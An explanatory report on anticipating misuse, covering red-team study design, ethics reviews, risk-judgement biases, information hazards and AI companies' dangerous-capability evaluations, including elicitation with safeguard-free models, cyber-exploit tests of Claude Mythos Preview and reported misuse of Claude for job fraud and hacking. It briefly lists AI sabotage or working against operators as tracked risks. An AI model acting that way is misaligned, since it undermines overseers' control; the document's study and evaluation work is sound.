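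Success rates were higher when instructions included examples (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without them) and lower when they explicitly defined harm (15.1%, compared with 18.7%). These differences are less reliable because the researchers did not add or remove examples and definitions separately. Both came with the original five sets of instructions, which also differed in other ways.

The testers were AI models, so people might respond differently to the same instructions. More importantly, the researchers measured how often a tester obtained a harm that the instructions had already named. A tester told to look for physical harm may succeed a hundred times without finding any kind of harm that nobody had foreseen. This may explain why examples seemed to help here, while sample aims seemed to make business students overlook more of their own. An example gives people something to imitate, which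 helps if the goal is more of the same but may not help them think of something different.

Even with this narrow measure, the kind of harm named in the instructions changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for the choice of model under test. So if a red team reports few harms, its instructions may be part of the reason. Feffer and colleagues warn that an exercise can't show that a model is free of harms not mentioned in its instructions. They recommend publishing the instructions, or at least describing them, with the results.

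Red-team studies rarely measure how varied their attacks are. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported how often attacks succeeded and only 11 measured variety. Even success is hard to define. When Wan and colleagues applied eight common ways of judging harm to the same answers, the success rate for one type of attack ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One method counts any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, so a language model's joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla would count as successful fake news, even if the model added that the story was false.

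A red team looking for unforeseen misuse could count kinds of harm instead of successful attempts. It could list the known categories in its instructions but reward testers for finding anything outside them.

### A panel that could hold up the money

In 2020, Stanford University began requiring applicants for grants from its AI institute to go through an Ethics and Society Review. Researchers write a statement, typically about a page long for a small grant, on how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. The institute chooses which proposals it wants to fund based on merit, and a panel of academics from fields such as philosophy, medicine and computer science comments on the statements. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from its broad field and one from outside it. The institute releases the money once the review is complete.

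The panellists know different things from the applicants, and their job is to find harms, but they are only partly independent because they work at the same university. The organisers kept the panellists' names off the first round of comments to protect relations between colleagues.

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that the panel considered 41 proposals in its first year. It asked for a further response on all 6 large proposals and 10 of the 35 small ones, or 39% of the total. It eventually supported every project.

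For 26 of the 35 small proposals, panellists raised an issue that the researchers had not mentioned. Researchers wrote about dual use in 10 of their statements, and panellists raised it as a new issue for 8 proposals. If those were 18 different proposals, the researchers missed dual use in 44% of the proposals where either group raised it. That figure resembles an omission rate, but nobody asked the researchers whether they accepted the panellists' additions.

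The review also showed that people with a stake in a project may notice a harm and then argue that it is unlikely, as researchers often did in early statements. The organisers changed the form so that researchers had to say what they would do about each risk. Researchers on a project to monitor the environment by remote sensing recognised that authoritarian governments could use their methods for mass surveillance, but argued that such governments already had the resources to do this themselves. The panellists replied that this argument relied on an untested assumption about what would attract a malicious user, but they let the project go ahead without requiring an answer.

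Afterwards, 58% of the researchers surveyed said that the review had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Interviews with 16 researchers gave a more modest picture:

| What researchers said about their project's design | Researchers |
|---|---|
| They could name a specific change | 4 |
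| It was too early to name one, but they expected the review to shape the project | 6 |
| The review had changed nothing | 5 |
| It might have changed something, but they had already collected their data | 1 |

One of the four was considering making privacy the main question of a project about monitoring well-being in buildings. Another changed how the project handled privacy and dual use. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure the researchers' attitudes beforehand. Some researchers applied for the grants partly because of the review, so they may have been unusually interested in ethics.

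Some of the benefit came before the panellists had read anything. One engineer said their team didn't want to embarrass itself in front of the panel, so it planned to spend two hours "coming up with bad ways of using this technology". Other researchers wanted more help with this stage. One complained it was very difficult to "poke holes in your own story" and asked for more specific questions.

The organisers have since added common concerns and examples to the form. By November 2024, they had reviewed more than 160 proposals, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants. Deliberate misuse had come up in 61% of its projects, compared with at most 18 of the 35 small proposals in the first year. Perhaps the new form led more people to think of misuse, or the projects had changed.

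One of the later projects closely resembled MegaSyn. A team planned to build software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. After reading the examples on the form, the team realised that someone could use the software to find harmful chemicals. It promised to publish the software's intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel pressed for stronger measures because it thought the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers consulted officials, companies and other scientists, decided the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel for more help.

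A list prompted the team to think of the misuse, and outsiders persuaded it to take the misuse more seriously. Stanford HAI doesn't date the project, and the team may already have heard of MegaSyn. The case also led the reviewers to develop guidance on misuse in biomedical AI. Stanford HAI reports that the guidance recommends researchers look for risks throughout a project and consult other people as they go.

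### Reviewers who arrive late

By the time a conference reviewer sees a paper, the research is usually finished. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, lets reviewers flag ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 446 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn and later reappeared in a new version. Their authors had changed nothing related to the concern in 217 of them and had mainly changed the wording in another 153. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 (17%), for example by removing personal details from data or adding a safety test.

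Nishi and colleagues also read 25 complete review histories. Authors often made concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after a rejection. New reviewers could not know about the earlier concerns. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors tell the next conference about earlier flags, and that conferences review ethics before researchers have collected their data.

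The 17% may be too low, because researchers who abandoned a project over a flag would not appear in the study. Some flags may also have been mistaken. Comparing the 17% with Stanford's 58% would be unfair, because the Stanford researchers described the review's influence in their own words, while Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in the papers. By a stricter standard, 4 of the 16 Stanford interviewees (25%) named a specific change, although 6 others were still at an early stage.

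Early review tied to funding still seems likely to work better, though neither study tested this directly. Changing a plan is cheaper than repeating an experiment, and an applicant waiting for money has a good reason to reply.

### Estimating what two groups missed

Two groups that list misuses independently can estimate how many they have both missed in the same way that biologists count the fish in a lake. If one group lists 12 misuses and another lists 10, with 6 in common, then

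estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The groups have seen 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different misuses between them, which leaves an estimated 4 that nobody has listed.

The estimate is too low if the groups share a blind spot. Suppose both groups are chemists, and there are 10 more misuses that only a finance expert would think of. The two lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 20. But the true total is 30, and the groups have missed 14 misuses instead of 4.

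Two groups with nothing in common can make a similar mistake because some misuses are more obvious than others. Suppose a tool has 10 obvious misuses and 30 obscure ones, and a group has a 90% chance of naming each obvious one and a 10% chance of naming each obscure one.

| | Obvious | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuses that exist | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Average number each group names | 9 | 3 | 12 |
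| Average number both groups name | 8.1 | 0.3 | 8.4 |

With these averages, the estimated total is 12 × 12 ÷ 8.4, or about 17. The groups have seen between 15 and 16 misuses, so they conclude that they have missed only one or two, when they have missed about 24.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a document or program, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, say that software inspections do not fully meet the method's assumptions, which makes the estimates too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version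 of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. Matching differently worded misuses loosely would make reviewers' lists overlap more and lower the estimate further.

The estimate can also be too high. If a group of chemists lists 12 misuses and a group of fraud investigators lists 10, with only 2 in common, the estimated total is 60. Some of that total may reflect misuses that neither group has seen, but some of it comes from each group searching mostly in its own area. Outsiders are useful because they know different things, but that difference also makes the estimate harder to trust.

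A small overlap between two groups' lists is still a good reason to keep looking for misuses, but a large one is a poor reason to stop unless the groups come from different fields. A company that finds a large overlap between two teams of its own engineers could ask a third group, from an unrelated field, to list misuses before seeing the engineers' lists, and then count how many are new.

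## What asking can cost

Asking a third group to list misuses takes an afternoon of the group's time and creates another document that could leak. It may also make those misuses seem more likely to the group than they otherwise would, because its members have just imagined them.

### How imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that something was true after having to explain or imagine how it might be. Hirt and Markman call this the explanation bias. More recently, Tešić and Hahn wrote that studies consistently find that an explanation for an event makes people more confident in it.

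Koehler argues that people who explain how something could happen temporarily assume it's true, then check how well it fits what they know. Suppose a father whose daughter is late home imagines that she has missed the last bus. She isn't answering her phone, and the buses are bad on Sundays. Both facts fit, so he becomes nearly sure, though they fit just as well with a long dinner at a friend's house. Treating one possibility as true changes what evidence he looks for and how he weighs it, so he gives the alternatives less consideration.

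By this account, any task that makes people treat a possibility as true, including a premortem, is enough to raise their confidence in it.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge the chance of a description, not of the event behind it. Each description has some support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that people see for it. If A and B are the only possibilities, then

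judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A. Splitting A into parts tends to raise its total support. People give a higher chance of dying from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than from "natural causes", although the two descriptions mean the same thing. The longer one may remind them of causes they had overlooked, or make them take the named causes more seriously.

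Suppose a team is estimating the chance that somebody will seriously misuse its product next year. Misuse has a support of 2 and no misuse has a support of 8, so the team puts the chance at 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. A colleague then describes misuse as three separate scenarios, with supports of 1.5, 1 and 1. The team now puts the chance at 3.5 ÷ 11.5, or about 30%, though it has no new evidence. If the team also lists reasons why nobody would bother, and the support for no misuse rises from 8 to 12, the chance falls to 3.5 ÷ 15.5, or about 23%.

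The 20% estimate may have been the mistake, rather than the 30%. The mechanics who barely noticed the missing branches of a fault tree gave too little weight to causes they couldn't see, and a team that has forgotten a whole class of misuse may do the same. The formula describes how an estimate moves when the description changes, but it doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Search planners and a missing hunter

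Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, tested the theory on 32 people who had planned an average of 26 searches for lost people. He showed them a map with a marked search area and asked them to estimate the chance that a missing hunter was inside it and the chance that he was outside. Half of them then rated five parts of the search area one at a time, while the others rated five routes by which the hunter could have left. Everyone then estimated the overall chances again.

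| What the group rated in parts | First overall estimate | Sum of the five parts | Final overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hunter is inside the area | 81% | 107% | 85% |
| The hunter is outside the area | 19% | 72% | 22% |

For 25 of the 32 planners, the parts added up to more than their first overall estimate. Yet only 11 planners raised that estimate afterwards, and the averages moved by just a few points. Experience did not prevent this, as 8 of the 16 more experienced planners raised their estimate, compared with 3 of the other 16, though that gap could be chance. Hill also cites a study in which physicians' estimates for a heart patient's possible outcomes added up to 164% on average.

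Thinking about the escape routes did little damage, but adding up the ratings would have nearly quadrupled the estimated chance that the hunter had left. A company that scores twenty misuses separately and adds up the scores would make the same error.

*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains such sums by random mistakes of memory instead. Suppose people judge a chance by counting the cases they remember, and count each one wrongly with probability d. Then

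average estimate = (1 − 2d) × true probability + d

Suppose d is 10% and three misuses, only one of which can happen, have true chances of 10%, 6% and 4%. People will rate them at about 18%, 15% and 13%, for a total of 46%. If they judge all three together, the true chance is 20% and they will say 26%. Each extra misuse on the list adds another 10 points to the gap between the total and the joint estimate. On this account, the gap doesn't come from people being swayed by a story, but adding up the ratings is just as bad an idea.

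### When more detail makes an event seem less likely

The splitting effect has mostly held up in repeat studies. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) found it when people estimated the carbon dioxide emissions from travel, and again in a second study. In a third study, it appeared only when people answered in percentages, not in tonnes. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four studies of a related effect with 603 Americans. People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week tend to think of two possibilities, yes and no. When asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven, one for each day, and give a lower chance. Most of the original results held up, but the effects were weaker, and one of the four studies found no consistent support.

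Other experiments found no effect, or the opposite one. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (2001), gave 162 students questions such as how likely it was that Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. The average answer across the questions was 56%. It was 57% when the questions named a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") and 45% when they named an atypical one, such as horses. The researchers think people who hear the general question already have something like tarantulas in mind, so mentioning tarantulas adds nothing, while mentioning horses makes the idea seem less plausible. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found the same pattern in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004).

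In six studies for *Unpacking Unpacking* (2011), Redden and Frederick found that describing an event in more detail often made it seem less likely, especially when people would easily have thought of the details anyway. A longer description is harder to take in, and people seem to treat that difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable.

None of these experiments was about misuse, but if people judge misuse the same way, a red team that opens its report with its strangest idea may leave managers less worried than a plain question would.

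### Scenarios as speculation

The virologist Angela Rasmussen thinks biosecurity has too many scenarios. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (October 2026), she calls the word "scenario" a euphemism for "speculative historical fiction about pathogens" and says people mostly use it when they have no evidence for their claims. She then offers her own scenario, in which virology laboratories behave as she thinks AI companies do, letting one virus after another escape and boasting about how dangerous the viruses are. She points out that real virologists work under several layers of regulation.

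She has a good case. A vivid story can persuade people without any evidence, and its author, who has spent weeks treating it as true, may be the person least able to judge it. Attaching a probability to the story doesn't necessarily help. Downes and Hobbs (2017) report that published estimates of the likelihood of a nuclear terrorist attack differ by up to a factor of a billion. If the most careful modellers disagree that much, a biosecurity panel's "5% by 2030" deserves little trust. Rules based on such stories also burden the scientists who must obey them.

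Scenario writers can reply that waiting for proof of a weapon may mean waiting for someone to use it. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates that AI-enabled bioweapons work. Some of the evidence also comes from real users. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that the AI company Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. These cases show that people ask for such help, but not that they would have succeeded or that all of them meant harm, since someone may hide their country just because the service isn't available there.

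A better reply is that leaving a possibility out also implies a probability, namely zero. Search planners know this problem well. According to Hill, the most common reason for a long delay in finding a lost person is that the person had left the search area and the planners were slow to look beyond it. Suppose a search would find the hunter 70% of the time if he were in the area, and it finds nothing. The new chance that he is outside is

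old chance outside ÷ (1 − 0.7 × old chance inside)

A planner who first put the chance that the target was outside the search area at 20% will now put it at 45%. One who started at 1% will say 3% and probably search the same woods again. One who started at zero will stay at zero no matter how many searches fail.

Rasmussen's criticism is therefore fair when people present a scenario as a forecast, but weaker when they use it as a question to investigate. Many authors do both in the same document, which is a reason to separate the two uses.

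### Listing first and rating later

People listing misuses shouldn't have to defend an idea as likely, or they will keep the odd ones to themselves. Other people should then rate the list, as with the ideas from a premortem. This only partly helps, because the raters also have to imagine each misuse as true for a moment to assess it.

Several precautions follow from the experiments. The raters can write down an overall estimate before they see the list, so that any later change is visible. They can also describe the harmless outcome in as much detail as the harmful one. For searches, Hill similarly suggests that half the planners work through the parts of the search area and the other half work through the ways the person could have left it. He warns that if everyone concentrated on the second task, they might give up on the original area too soon.

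The raters could also estimate frequencies, such as how many of 100 similar products somebody would seriously misuse within a year. Tversky and Koehler found a smaller gap between the parts and the whole when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities.

Even a calm rater has a problem that people planning a search for a lost hunter don't, because the hunter isn't studying their plan. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that terrorists can research their options before choosing one, so the probabilities they act on may differ from those of even well-trained, unbiased experts. It may be more useful to rate what the product makes easier, for whom, and what it would take to prevent misuse. The team can answer those questions partly by examining its own product, without guessing what a stranger is thinking.

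### True information that causes harm

Asking can also do harm even when nobody misjudges the odds. If a misuse on the list is real, the list may help somebody carry it out, which makes it an information hazard. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) included true information that might spread as well as true information that already has. He thought people easily overlook such hazards because they are subtler than physical threats.

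*Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's scheme, includes three relevant kinds. A list of houses whose owners are on holiday is a data hazard. The insight that holiday photographs reveal who is away is an idea hazard, because a burglar can use it even without a list. A newspaper that puts this insight on its front page creates an attention hazard, even if most burglars had already heard of it. The MegaSyn researchers published the idea but withheld the data.

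People trying to prevent harm can cause it by drawing attention to a danger. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites two cases. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that they considered such weapons useful and developed its own. Much later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological programme.

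Secrecy can backfire too, so Lewis and colleagues don't conclude that scientists should keep quiet. In 2013, researchers reported what seemed to be a new form of a bacterial toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse, which also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the claims that had made the toxin alarming.

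In 2001, Australian scientists who were trying to control mice altered a mouse virus and found that it killed even vaccinated animals. Some people feared that the same change would help a related human virus escape a vaccine. The Australian government thought it was safer to publish, largely because another group might otherwise make such a change without realising what it could do. Other scientists at the same institution said the result had been predictable and nobody should have attempted the work. If they were right, asking beforehand how the work could be misused could have avoided the choice between publishing the result and hiding it.

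Trying to hide a result after it has been announced can be the worst option. In 2011, a Dutch virologist told a conference how his laboratory had made a bird flu virus more contagious. An American advisory board then recommended against publishing his paper and another like it, and the argument spread to governments and the World Health Organization. Lewis and colleagues warn that public disputes like this draw attention to the information and show bad actors which approaches experts fear most.

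### Who should hear about a misuse

When a misuse exercise includes more people, there are more dangerous ideas to leak and more people who could leak them. If each participant has a 1% chance of leaking the list, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 5 people and 33% with 40. The number of new ideas grows more slowly, because people's lists overlap. But if nobody asks, the toolmakers stay as unaware as Ekins and Urbina were before their invitation, and defenders can't prepare for a misuse they have never heard of.

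Lewis and colleagues suggest considering who the likely misusers are. If they are few and highly skilled, they probably know an obvious idea already or will soon find it, so sharing it mostly helps defenders. If they are numerous and unskilled, sharing it may give many of them a step they could not manage alone. Von Csefalvay's remark that nearly everyone in computational drug design already knew of MegaSyn's misuse is therefore only partly reassuring, since most people work outside that field.

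The danger of a piece of information also depends on how much it adds to what is already available. Lewis and colleagues compare some risks to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous one to publish. They recommend caution when the danger is unclear, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it.

Scientists and officials have used or proposed several compromises between telling everyone and telling no one:

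| Practice | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Closed session | Miller and Rosenblum's unrecorded government premortem | Nobody can easily check whether the group acted on it |
| Withheld detail | The sequence of the supposedly new toxin | Other scientists are slower to find mistakes |
| Verified access | Lewis and colleagues' proposal to check who sees particular information | Useful outsiders may not get in |
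| Staged disclosure | The mirror-life warning, which went from two scientists to a circle of specialists and then to the public | Others in the field wait longer to hear about the danger |

Staged disclosure seems the best of these when a fear is still uncertain, because specialists can try to refute it before it reaches the newspapers. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish point out that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefit of sharing an idea with little of the risk. The mirror-life warning was published nearly three years after Esvelt's dinner with Relman. That delay was tolerable because nobody could yet build a mirror bacterium, but it would be much too long for a misuse of software already on sale.

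Before the exercise starts, a team should decide which practice to follow. Lewis and colleagues recommend predicting which work will produce dangerous information, then releasing that information in the way that most favours defenders over attackers. The organiser of a misuse exercise could decide in advance who keeps the list, who will act on it and how much detail people write down. An entry can name a kind of harm and the feature that makes it easier without explaining how to cause it.

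Testing a misuse is usually riskier than listing it. Ekins and Urbina had only a general idea of the misuse until they ran MegaSyn to check it, which left them with a file of molecules to protect. A team checking whether a frightening scenario is realistic may have to create the information it fears, unless it can find a narrower question to test, as some funders of mirror-life research are trying to do.

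## How AI developers assess the dangers of their own models

Before a major release, companies that build large AI models deliberately test them for dangerous misuses, such as helping someone with a biology degree make a weapon. The rules for these dangerous-capability evaluations include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Each company wrote its own rules and can change them.

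### What the companies look for

| Company | Areas with thresholds | How it adds an area |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; AI that might sabotage important work; automated research | The chief executive and a safety officer propose a change, and the board approves it |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI | The risk must meet five criteria |
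| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and AI that works against its operators | Staff keep assessing whether other areas could pose severe risks |

Some of these entries concern AI that acts against its makers' wishes or speeds up research, neither of which is misuse in itself.

OpenAI's criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A "severe" harm is one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. "Plausible" means that someone can identify a path from the model to the harm, so a misuse that nobody has imagined cannot meet the criteria. The requirement that a risk be measurable can also exclude well-known dangers. For example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons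 to a separate list of areas that need more research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons without access to secret information.

The companies disagree even about familiar dangers. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework because the risk did not fit its criteria, and said it would rely on rules for users and on investigating misuse instead. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list. Both companies had obviously thought of election propaganda, but they disagreed about whether their frameworks should cover it.

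OpenAI once had a more explicit plan for dangers nobody had thought of. In the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, it promised a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk. Under the 2025 version, the company chooses its categories through a broad assessment that draws on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and governments.

### From a danger to a decision

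A company goes through several steps between choosing a risk area and releasing a model, and a misuse can get past all of them. For example, people used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write spam for dubious medical products. Such spam does too little damage to count as a severe harm, so companies can reasonably deal with it under their ordinary rules for users. But a much worse misuse that nobody had imagined would get past the same steps in the same way.

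The company first chooses its risk areas. None of the three lists has an entry for quack medicine.

Next, the developer writes threat models. One of Anthropic's covers people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon, and another covers a well-funded team that wants to invent a new one. Google DeepMind identifies "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, then sets its thresholds at the minimum ability a model would need to follow them. Nobody has written a similar threat model for the miracle-cure seller.

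The company then builds tests. OpenAI starts with automated tests, which measure something easier than the real harm, such as whether a model can solve problems with laboratory work. It may follow them with expert reviews or experiments by outside laboratories. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a more direct method, an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a task. People with doctorates in biology used the model to plan a catastrophe on paper. Experts then judged whether the plans were feasible, and every plan had critical flaws.

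Nobody in that trial would have seen an advertisement for a miracle cure. The company may well test how persuasively its model writes advertisements, but it would treat a high score as a selling point. MegaSyn's makers thought of its ability to predict toxicity in much the same way.

In the fourth step, called elicitation, testers try to draw out everything the model can do. They use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, give it tools such as web search, and rewrite their instructions when it fails. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

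A small change in a test can change how capable a model appears. Anthropic asked several models to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser, and almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better than before. Sonnet could apparently recognise the two most promising flaws but not make good use of them, so removing them helped it, just as ruling out the familiar checkmate helped the chess players. But even perfect elicitation only gives a better answer to the question the testers chose. In this case it would show how well a model attacks browsers, but the test would not cover miracle cures.

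Staff then compare the results with a threshold. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" for a model that would significantly increase an existing danger and "Critical" for one that would create a new kind of danger. Under Google DeepMind's rules, a model that reaches none of the listed levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". The company reasons that such a model should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm, but that follows only if the list covers all the severe harms.

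The last step is deciding whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders accept or reject it, overseen by a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the safety officer decide. At both companies, the people deciding can't consider a misuse that nobody has written down, even if they have hundreds of pages about weapons.

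### Expected and observed misuse

OpenAI began letting outside developers use GPT-3 in June 2020. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, malware. It then caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including medical spam and racist role-play. It had not anticipated some of these misuses and had not expected others to be so common.

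Failing to think of a misuse and misjudging how common it will be are different mistakes, and a longer list of possible misuses would have prevented only the first. OpenAI did not say which misuses it had failed to think of and which it had misjudged. The paper that introduced GPT-3 had already named spam as a possible misuse, so OpenAI's mistake about medical spam was probably, at least in part, misjudging how common it would be.

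OpenAI had also designed its defences for the misuse it expected. It worried about long propaganda articles, so it limited the length of the text GPT-3 could produce. In a pilot study, the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater danger, because they can draw attention to misleading material that already exists.

AI companies now publish reports on misuse they have caught. In August 2025 Anthropic described North Korean workers who had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. That November, it described a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state, which had used Claude to do most of the hacking. The job fraud, like the medical spam, relied on abilities the company sells, in this case writing software and professional English.

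By contrast, nearly everyone expected AI to be misused for cyberattacks. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years by improving existing methods. According to Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the International AI Safety Report discussed AI-assisted attacks in largely hypothetical terms in 2025 and described real incidents in 2026.

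Reports of real incidents leave out misuse that nobody detected. A company can monitor people who use a model on its servers, but not people who download a model and run it on their own computers.

### Experts who were wrong about the date

People can also foresee a danger and misjudge how soon it will arrive. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with excellent records. One question was when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect this until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, which helped develop the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already done it.

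The experts had also estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model reached that score. By their own reasoning, the risk was already about five times as high as they thought. Such epidemics are too rare for anyone to check the 1.5% estimate, and a model that scores well on a written test may not make someone much more able to cause one.

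The institute described the danger to these experts, so they did not have to imagine it. They misjudged what existing models could do, and running the test corrected that mistake. This is a good argument for dangerous-capability evaluations, because once somebody has thought of the right question, a test can give a much better answer than an expert's guess.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Their tests showed that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In April, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public. It gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could strengthen their defences, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

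Anthropic made this decision outside its scaling policy, which sets out its main safety rules. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and the company stated that the policy did not require it to hold the model back. So a company can act on a danger even when its policy sets no threshold for it. However, AI developers had already considered cyberattacks, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind both tracked them and Anthropic had tested earlier models for hacking ability.

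Some people suspected Anthropic of making a sales pitch. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that the company was boasting of a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. A few outsiders did have access, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested the model and called it "a step up" from earlier ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

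The fullest outside review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates two skills that Anthropic had claimed, one of which is exploiting known flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measured this skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence was less clear for the other skill, finding flaws in the first place. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, so people were also looking much harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models had already been very good at finding flaws. It thought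 Mythos Preview probably improved on them by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

Anthropic's alarm was therefore partly justified, but perhaps too sweeping. In June, Anthropic released the next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked tasks in high-risk areas such as hacking. Claude Mythos 5 lacked those safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners.

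### Whether companies can judge their own models

Before a release, the company knows its model better than anyone else. Its staff can test several versions, including ones without safeguards, and may spend weeks using the model for their own work. The company can also hire specialists in fields its staff don't know well. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic brought in two experts on defence against chemical weapons, among others. After a release, the company can see what people do with the model, which is how OpenAI learned of the medical spam.

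A company can also act quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, disclosed that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. Its staff had reached that conclusion the night before, and an outside inspector would probably not have had access to the model by then.

A company that assesses its own model also wants to sell it, which may bias the assessment. A serious danger may delay a release for months while competitors go ahead, so the company may play some dangers down. It may exaggerate others because a frightening result can be good publicity, as the sceptics of Mythos Preview pointed out.

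Companies also set their own thresholds, and they can change them after seeing a result. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, one of its thresholds was whether a model could "significantly help" a capable team develop new biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading the model, like many others, already did so, because it made people more productive in general. The company said it had meant much greater help, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the wording. In May it revised the threshold, which now requires a model to stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists.

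The new definition may well be better, and Anthropic listed the change in its public record. But when one company sets the threshold, tests its own model and judges the results, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrects the threshold or loosens it.

Competition also affects companies' safety rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if it announces the change and the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. These arguments are reasonable, but they mean that whether a company considers a model safe enough can depend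 partly on what its competitors release.

Outside testers could provide a check, but they often have little time. In one outside test of its ability to do AI research, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five insights from unpublished work. Anthropic describes the evaluation as "severely time constrained", so the model might have done better with more time. The test did not cover misuse, but a rushed search for misuse would have the same problem. Anthropic's own staff found mistakes late in the process that could have made them underestimate the model, and the company was not confident that they had found them all.

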